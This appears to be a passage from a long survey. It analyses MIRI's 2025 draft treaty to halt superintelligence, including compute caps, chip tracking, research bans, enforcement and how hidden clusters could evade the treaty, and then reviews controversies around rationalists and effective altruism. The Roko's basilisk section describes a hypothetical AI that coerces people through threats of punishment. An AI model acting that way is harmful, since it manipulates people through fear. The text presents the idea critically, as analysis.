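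## November 2025: MIRI's draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares's book called for a worldwide ban, and MIRI posted a first draft of the terms on the book's website as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. On 18 November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles in the style of a real treaty, with notes explaining the choices made. Scher and colleagues called their numbers best guesses and admitted that no government was ready to sign, but they wanted a text to exist in case governments changed their minds.

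The first version gave a central international authority most of the responsibility for detecting violations. The November version leaves this mainly to the United States and China, which already have large intelligence agencies and wouldn't trust anyone else's findings about each other.

### Who would be in charge

Under Article I, every member promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the article treats any unauthorised AI development above the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

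Article III sets up an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, which must both agree before it acts. A technical body does the daily work. Its head can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because most frontier AI development happens in these two countries, and because they thought the two could together persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. MIRI compared the coalition to a defensive military alliance. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor might need a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

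Other countries would have very little say. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions or add them as members, but amendments would take effect as soon as the existing Council members agreed. France or India could join under one set of rules and later be bound by different ones. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would declare itself bound and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

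### Limits on training

Article IV limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data first, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

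The cap is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So they picked a level at which they thought models were safe and left a margin in case training methods improved. They pointed out that the naval powers accepted limits below their existing strength in 1922, when the Washington treaty made them scrap dozens of warships.

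### Finding and watching the chips

The agreement measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that companies use to train AI. Under Article V, any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the amount in 16 H100s), must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre, but they would still own them and could use them remotely.

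Countries get 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. They then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. An appendix to the draft has a slower timetable, under which even an honest country would miss the 120-day deadline. Governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but would have two years to find the rest.

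Article VI covers new chips, which are much easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

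Article VII covers how the chips are used. Inspectors would watch data centres in person and through tamper-proof cameras, measure their electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. Training a model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing models to run. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

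### How long would a small cluster take?

The limit of 16 H100s only makes sense together with the training cap. The time to train a model is

time = FLOP cap / (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision the authors assume. They also assume 50% utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The largest permitted undeclared cluster, 16 H100s, could therefore do 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision begins, and two years to reach the cap.

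Two years is long enough to deter most people. A more determined group could reach the cap in about a week by linking a hundred such clusters in different buildings, if the connections were fast enough. This would be illegal, since the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but it would be hard to detect. Barnett (2026) warned in *The Closing Window* that AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train models across distant sites.

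Training also gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, close to the rate MIRI had given the Commerce Department in 2024. The cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP on paper, but a cheat needs less and less computation to build a model as good as the cap was meant to prevent. If the trend continued during a halt, the 16 chips would need:

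| Years after the halt begins | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

A little after the fourth year, nobody would have to report the training. The threefold rate is the bottom of Barnett's range, which runs from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, one year of progress would cut the two years to 12 days.

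### Why the draft restricts research

Without limits on research, the technical body would have to keep lowering the cap and looking for smaller clusters, until it was inspecting people's home computers. Scher and colleagues thought this would be wrong even if it worked. They also worried about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different kind of AI might hardly need special chips.

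Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Researchers could still use AI to discover drugs, model the climate or control robots. The technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which only to supervise. Members couldn't fund, publish or teach the banned research.

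Under the draft treaty, a graduate student who found a cheaper way to train a neural network could commit a crime by telling anyone. The closest precedent the paper cites is a 1946 American law under which information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The precedent is weak, partly because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it got that far. Training methods are also part of everyday computer science, whereas hardly anyone needs to know how to build a hydrogen bomb.

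The restrictions would also hinder the safety research that the halt is meant to make time for. Had Article VIII been in force when reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed, officials would have had to decide whether it counted as safety research or as a way to make models more capable, and it was both. MIRI had found it hard to tell in advance which of its insights might help people build dangerous AI, and officials in the technical body would probably find it no easier.

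Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they aren't happy to propose it. Their reasoning is sound for a halt that has to last decades but weaker for a short pause, since the two-year figure would fall only to eight months after a year of ordinary progress. Barnett thought governments would probably need some limits on research for anything longer than a few months.

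### Watching the researchers

Article IX would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimated that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this possible. They also wanted to help people whose work the agreement would end. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others opened a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

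*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) listed 28 ways to enforce the research limits or make violations less likely. Some are fairly ordinary, such as rewarding whistleblowers or having an AI check a company's code for banned methods. Others include lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and secure offices where phones are banned. Scher warned that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

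He also cited a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than 8 H100s. This is a problem for the treaty, which would let anyone own twice that many without declaring them. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a big cluster to test its own. Inspectors at the declared data centres could look for training methods that nobody had used before the halt.

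Scher guessed that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, it would take twenty years instead of two before 16 chips could do in 81 days what had once taken them two years. The delay would probably be shorter, because the people who carried on would concentrate on the best ideas, but a research ban that many people broke could still delay progress considerably.

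The estimate assumes that people do the research. Inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists, but an AI that does research can run in as many copies as the available chips allow. Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

### Whistleblowers, inspections and force

Secret projects need builders, suppliers and engineers, and Article X is meant to make it safe for any of them to report the work. It forbids members to punish whistleblowers or their relatives, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offers them asylum. These protections could work well when a company runs the project. But an officer who reported a secret military project would be accusing the government that had promised to protect them, so the offer of asylum abroad matters much more than the promise.

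A member that suspects cheating can ask for a surprise inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse, although nobody has ever used its procedure. The draft's inspections are therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. A veto would look very suspicious, though, and both countries would still have spies and satellites to watch each other.

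Under Article XI, a country accused of breaking the rules must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Council can then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

If that fails, Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Members may use them against anyone building superintelligence or about to, whether or not their country has joined. They must try sanctions and diplomacy first unless there is no time. They must explain publicly what they are attacking and why, stop when the danger has passed, and take no territory. The other members agree not to retaliate. As precedents, the authors cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

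Yudkowsky had asked for much the same thing in TIME in 2023, without the safeguards. The safeguards are better than nothing, but a country can strike first and face the Council's review afterwards. The Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. A nuclear power whose data centres have just been bombed is also unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate. The threat of a strike is credible against small countries, but between the United States and China the agreement would have to depend on both governments believing that superintelligence would kill their own people too.

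Most countries that refused to join would face milder pressure. Members wouldn't sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and might impose sanctions. Countries that joined could keep their chips and buy more.

### Leaving the agreement and ending the halt

Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits are still low enough, and Article XIV requires a review conference every three years. Under Article XV the agreement has no end date. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or destroy all its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and the remaining members may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence. The drafters had North Korea in mind, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

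The authors are much less definite about how the halt would end. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a record of solving problems over many years and agree on which methods work. They also suggest strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. These conditions are not in the fifteen articles, and the authors say the details are open to debate. Because the Council needs consensus to relax the limits, either the United States or China could keep the halt going indefinitely.

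It's hard to write a better test, because nobody knows what proof of alignment would look like. But the lack of one matters a lot. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that chance is the same when the halt ends, people have only postponed the risk and gone without the benefits in the meantime. The halt is worth much more if people use the time to lower the risk. Scher and colleagues also admitted that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and abandoning the agreement so they can build it themselves.

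### Earlier treaties

Two years before, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had published a much shorter draft. Andrea Miotti then worked at Conjecture, a London AI company, and went on to lead ControlAI. The two drafts have the same cap but not much else in common:

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
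| Supervision | From 10²¹ FLOP | From 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the cap | Nobody may keep or use them | People may go on using them |
| Chips | Countries report their own large concentrations | Inspectors monitor all clusters above 16 H100s |
| Research | No limits | Bans on much general AI research |
| Enforcement | An agency that members would negotiate later | The United States and China, with a technical body |
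| Leaving | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice and the surrender of chips |
| Ending the halt | The agency decides, on compelling evidence of safety | The United States and China decide together |

Miotti dealt with better algorithms by having members meet every year to review the cap. This keeps the treaty simpler and does not restrict scientists, but it runs into the problem of ever-smaller clusters. Although the two caps were the same number, MIRI's was looser in effect. The compute needed to train a model of a given capability was falling threefold a year, so 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 could achieve roughly what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ in 2023. MIRI's cap was still the strictest of four proposals from 2025 compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The others set their caps between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

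Both drafts borrow from arms control, which has a better record than many people assume. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention and verifiably destroyed most of them. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile bases despite their deep distrust.

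Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and the world has so far survived. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the world might not survive even one such failure of its proposed agreement. AI is also harder to control than plutonium, because a country that hands over a model may have kept a copy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures would be enough.

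### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, concluded that hidden data centres were the weakest point of any such agreement. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers, which stand out on a fairly small building. One researcher's software found every data centre above that size in a set of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

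These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that if a government hid its sites, even those with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that much of the rest could probably be traced, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

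By the training formula, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the cap in just over a day. In about four months it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's SB 1047 would have applied. The 16-chip limit would not constrain anyone able to hide a cluster that large.

MIRI answers that, besides looking for buildings, governments could follow sales records and power lines and question the people who install cooling systems. New chips would be monitored from the factory onward, so a hidden stockpile couldn't easily grow, and AI chips usually last only a few years. This is a good reason to think cheating would get harder with time, but it's less reassuring about the first two or three years, when the hidden chips would still be working.

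### Models that already exist

MIRI wrote the draft for the AI of 2025. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models probably couldn't do much to advance AI research by themselves, so it seemed safe to let people keep running them. They warned that if this changed, inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive.

The situation has since changed. METR's estimate that AI was behind most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that some existing models can already contribute a great deal. Barnett explains that this is so hard to undo because a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a cluster small enough that nobody would have to declare it. Nobody knows how to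 check a country's claim that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

MIRI was still presenting the draft in a short summary in May 2026, and Scher and colleagues published it in conference proceedings that July. The abstract still describes the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today". That opinion was defensible in November 2025 but became harder to defend with each new model. The most capable models are mostly still on the companies' own computers, which makes control easier as long as nobody steals them.

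A halt that starts well could still become less stable over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two rival countries. In his example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it could no longer learn from the leader's progress. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret project could catch up in less than six months, leaving the other country less time to notice and respond. Deterring cheating then takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

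In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries could never have sustained one. He invented many of the inputs for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it makes the Council's power to limit chip production look more important than its brief mention in Article VI suggests.

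### Would China agree, and should anyone?

A MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, collects statements since 2017 in which Chinese officials and prominent figures said they wanted to work with other countries on governing AI. These statements are evidence that China would talk, but not that it would take the much bigger step of letting American inspectors into its data centres. The same doubt applies to the United States, which would have to admit Chinese inspectors and also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues conceded that neither government was worried enough in 2025. They expected this to change if leaders came to understand the danger, and proposed starting with small steps, such as hotlines, joint declarations and sharing the locations of large data centres.

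The objection about state power is at least as serious. The agreement would let two governments, one of them a one-party state, decide what computer scientists everywhere may study. The authors admit that governments could abuse this power, and suggest limiting the abuse through narrow legal powers and more openness. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. But they also think nobody is on course to align one. If they're right, those few people wouldn't control it either, and the comparison is between a risk of tyranny and a risk of extinction. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy has more reason to fear control by a few people, but less reason to want the halt.

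Scher and colleagues list lost benefits and damage to industry among the drawbacks but do not try to estimate them. People would keep the AI they had and could get new narrow systems for medicine and science, but they would lose the benefits of better general models, perhaps for decades. Some of those models might have saved many lives.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* asks less of governments than the draft treaty does. He recommends that they track AI chips, keep chip-making in a few places, develop better monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do. These measures would not stop anyone from building AI, and they would also help a government that only wanted to slow development. He thinks governments should start now because some changes, such as the release of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse, and nobody can predict which one will make a halt unworkable.

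## Scandals and ideological criticism up to 2025

Many opponents of a halt argue about the people who want one and hardly mention treaties or chips. By 2025 critics had accused rationalists and effective altruists of racism, sexual misconduct, fraud and buying political influence, and prosecutors had charged members of one breakaway group with murder. Some of these accusations are well founded. The movement's record is fair evidence for outsiders who have to decide how far to trust its judgement, but it can't settle whether superintelligence would be safe.

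### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko posted a thought experiment that many people now know better than anything else on the site. He imagined an otherwise kind superintelligent AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist but didn't help build it. People later called the thought experiment Roko's basilisk, after the mythical monster that kills anyone who looks into its eyes, because only those who have heard of the AI are at risk.

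It seems impossible for an AI to influence people who lived before it. Roko got around this with ideas from decision theory, which are easiest to see in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. One box holds £1,000, and a second holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the second. A predictor has already put the million in the second box if it expected you to take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability p, your average winnings are

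second box only: p × £1,000,000

both boxes: £1,000 + (1 − p) × £1,000,000

Taking only the second box does better whenever p is above 0.5005. Many philosophers would still take both, since nothing you do now can change what is inside. Yudkowsky would take only the second, and he had developed a theory in which your choice should take account of anyone able to predict it. In Roko's version, people today predict what the AI will do. If they foresee that it will punish them, they may work harder to build it, so an AI that wanted to exist sooner would have a reason to be one that punishes people.

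The argument fails for several reasons. Once the AI exists, punishing people uses resources and can't make it exist earlier. Nobody today can predict a future superintelligence in nearly enough detail for the threat to work, and an AI gains nothing by threatening people who ignore threats. You could just as easily imagine an AI that punishes everyone who helped, much as Pascal's mugger could promise anything he liked.

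Yudkowsky rejected the argument too. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky also worried that a better version might work. The ban made the basilisk famous, and in 2014 Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Many readers assumed that rationalists believed in it. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong writer, answered that only a few users took it very seriously. MIRI's Rob Bensinger added that Roko had meant it as a reason not to build such an AI.

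The episode is weak evidence about what rationalists believe, but it shows bad judgement by the site's founder. It also shows that a long abstract argument can badly frighten some of the people who follow it, even when one of its steps is wrong.

### Race science, neoreaction and the *New York Times*

Rationalists take pride in arguing politely about views that most people find repugnant. Curtis Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, was an early commenter on Overcoming Bias. Neoreactionaries want to replace democracy with something like a company under an all-powerful chief executive. Michael Anissimov, who had handled publicity for MIRI, became a neoreactionary writer. In 2013 Alexander wrote a long explanation of neoreactionary ideas and then a longer refutation. Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2020 that rationalists had given "safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas",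 including scientific racism.

That June, Alexander learned that Cade Metz of the *New York Times* was writing about Slate Star Codex and intended to print his full name. He took the blog down, saying he had received death threats and that his psychiatric patients shouldn't be able to find his opinions. Thousands of people signed a petition asking the paper to leave his name out. He later quit his job, revealed his surname (Siskind) himself, and started Astral Codex Ten in January 2021.

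The *Times* article appeared three weeks later and said that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, who had proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that the post in question was about poverty and that he had agreed with Murray about that. His complaint was reasonable because most readers would have taken the sentence to be about race. But within days a former acquaintance, Topher Brennan, published what he said was a 2014 email from Alexander, which called claims about biological differences between human groups probably at least partly correct. In January 2025 Alexander openly defended some very low estimates of average IQ in poor countries, while arguing that bad health and schooling could explain them.

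In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians list, in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, condemned his words. Oxford University investigated and told him that it did not consider him a racist. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that several speakers at a forecasting conference in Berkeley had promoted race science or eugenics. Manifold, a prediction-market company, had organised the conference at Lightcone's venue.

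Defenders say that bad ideas do less harm when somebody answers them in public. This may be true, but an unusually tolerant forum also attracts people whom other forums ban. Alexander himself had made much the same point, writing that a refuge from witch-hunts will fill up with witches. Suppose 1% of potential commenters hold racist views and, because they are unwelcome elsewhere, are ten times as likely as anyone else to join. They will make up about 9% of the forum, and other people may leave because of them.

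These views are logically unrelated to the argument about AI, so a reader can think Alexander is badly wrong about IQ and still agree with him about fish farms. But a reader who thinks he weighs evidence poorly on one subject has some reason to check his work on another.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most successful follower of MacAskill's advice to get rich and give the money away. The two had met when Bankman-Fried was a student, and by 2022 he owned FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. That February he launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser, and by September it had committed about $160 million to projects meant to improve the long-term future. He and his colleagues had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, most of the company's second funding round.

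FTX collapsed in November 2022, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that they probably could not pay many of the grants they had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some organisations had already hired people in expectation of money that never arrived, and others had to give back what they had spent or saved. The charity Effective Ventures returned about $27 million to the bankrupt FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for long-term causes while it decided which were still worth making. The movement had briefly had two very large donors and now depended on one again. FTX's creditors benefited from the Anthropic shares, which the bankruptcy managers sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

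Critics blamed the movement's habit of multiplying probabilities by values. In March 2022 Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and anyone who keeps playing to maximize expected value will almost certainly lose everything.

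MacAskill answered that effective altruists had always warned against doing wrong for a good cause, and quoted his own book in support. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that people should distrust any argument for breaking moral rules for the greater good, because people are good at inventing such arguments. In March 2023, TIME reported that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several effective altruist leaders about his conduct years earlier. A law firm working for Effective Ventures found no evidence that the organization's leaders had known about the fraud.

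FTX doesn't prove that expected-value reasoning made Bankman-Fried a criminal, since many people steal from customers without a philosophical motive. The warnings are more damaging to the movement, because its leaders were supposed to be unusually good at judging unlikely disasters and failed to look hard at one that would have cost them their second-largest source of money.

### Breakdowns, closed groups and sexual misconduct

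In March 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on mental breakdowns in the Bay Area community. One of the people it described was Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who had a psychotic episode in 2017 and had written about it on LessWrong. She thought secrecy at work and constant talk of the end of the world had contributed.

Nobody has counted the cases or the people in the community carefully enough to tell whether this happened more often among rationalists than among other people. Doctors see roughly 30 new cases of psychosis a year for every 100,000 adults, and more among the young. At that rate, a community of 1,000 people would have about three cases in ten years even if AI played no part. Still, it's plausible that believing you may be among the few people able to save the world is bad for someone who is already unwell.

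In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk, 2025), the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan examined the community's most troubled small groups. In one, members spent so long examining each other's minds that they began to worry about demons. Brennan thought the Sequences attracted young people by promising a much better way to think, and that some of them followed the first confident person who claimed to have found it. Groups went wrong most easily when their members lived and worked together, saw few outsiders and had no practical task to keep them grounded. The essay is an insider's judgement from a handful of cases, but it is more useful than calling the whole movement a cult because it describes warning signs that people can watch for.

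TIME reported in February 2023 that seven women connected to effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Some said men had used the community's acceptance of open relationships to pressure them. Several women gave Bloomberg Businessweek similar accounts of rationalist circles. Most of these allegations have not been tested in court. A trustee of Effective Ventures recognised himself in the TIME article, apologised publicly and resigned. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it had already known about several of the cases and had acted on some.

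Neither article could establish whether misconduct was more common than in other young, mostly male circles. But the community's way of life made it harder to complain, since the same man might be a woman's housemate, her friend's partner and an adviser on whether her project got a grant.

### Fellows in Congress

Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon on 13 October 2023, while the Senate was holding its AI forums. It reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid the salaries of AI specialists it placed in congressional offices, committees and federal agencies. Bordelon's sources worried that these fellows would focus lawmakers on the risk of human extinction and draw attention away from problems such as bias. He also pointed to a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Karnofsky was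 married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and a licensing system for advanced AI might protect such companies from smaller competitors.

Horizon replied that it chose its fellows independently, that Open Philanthropy didn't direct their work, and that the fellows held a range of views. Other organisations had placed scientists in Congress for decades, and some of those programmes took money from technology companies. In December Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research institute that had helped the White House with President Biden's order on AI. RAND denied that donors influenced its conclusions.

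Politico found real influence but no sign that anyone had broken a rule. A donor can achieve a lot without instructing fellows, just by paying for people who already care about the subject. The same is true of companies, and more than 450 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023. The conflict of interest over Anthropic was the strongest part of the reporting, but it applies poorly to MIRI, because the halt MIRI advocates would end Anthropic's main business. Officials revived the accusation of hidden influence in 2026.

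### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that the race to build AGI grew out of seven related movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that people will spread through space and merge with machines. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded an AI research institute after Google forced her out in 2020.

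Gebru and Torres trace these movements to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that later transhumanists kept the aim of making better people but replaced selective breeding with technology and individual choice. In their account, billionaires then funded AGI in the hope of a machine-made utopia, while the systems that companies built along the way harmed workers and minorities. They also argue that engineers can test a machine with a definite job but cannot properly test AGI, because nobody can specify everything it should do.

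Some of the history is correct. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson met on the Extropians list, and the same few donors appear repeatedly. But an idea's origins don't show that it is false, or that the people who hold it now share the aims of those who held it first. In 2023 James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and his co-author Eli Sennesh objected that the label presents a loose set of movements as a conspiracy and leaves out transhumanism's left-wing tradition. Effective altruism owes more to Peter Singer's arguments about famine than to the pursuit of immortality.

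The label also predicts very little about what people want done about AI. It covers Kurzweil, who looks forward to the Singularity, and Yudkowsky, who would support bombing a data centre to prevent it. Gebru and Torres want people to stop trying to build AGI, so on the main practical question they are closer to MIRI than Kurzweil is.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Gebru and her allies had made a more testable claim in March 2023, in their reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They said imaginary future dangers were distracting people from real ones, such as worker exploitation, data theft and the growing power of a few companies.

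Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants in every group remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

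The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result, and noted that Hoes was unlikely to be biased in the community's favour, since she had dismissed its fears on Twitter as "sci-fi doom". The study is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it can't settle the version about institutions, because senators have limited time for hearings even if people can worry about both problems at once. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, workers and privacy as well as the most powerful models, which suggests that politicians can attend to both. It is harder to judge whether the two causes compete for money. Open Philanthropy could have spent its AI grants on algorithmic bias, but without its fear of extinction it would more likely have spent them on malaria or pandemics.

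### The Zizians

Prosecutors attribute the most serious crimes on this list to people who had turned against the community. Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, came to the Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to work on AI safety, and took part in rationalist events. She combined the movement's decision theory with radical veganism and anarchism, and a few young people, several of them very good at mathematics or computing, gathered around her. Outsiders call them Zizians. According to her lawyers' filings, described in ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

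The group was hostile to MIRI and to CFAR, which organised the rationality workshops. Evan Ratliff reported in *Wired* in 2025 that its members had accused the two organisations of discriminating against transgender people, paying off someone who had alleged sexual misconduct, and ignoring animals in their plans for friendly AI. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others who were protesting outside a CFAR gathering in Sonoma County. One of them was Alexander Leatham, a promising mathematics student whose life began to unravel after the arrest, according to Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025).

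Police link the group to six deaths, two of them of its own members. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) sets out the cases, some of which have moved on since:

| Deaths | Who faces charges | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in California, 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Several postponements; in early 2026 the court was still examining whether Dao was fit for trial |
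| Richard and Rita Zajko, in Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies any part in it |
| Curtis Lind, in California, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| The border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty; before trial |

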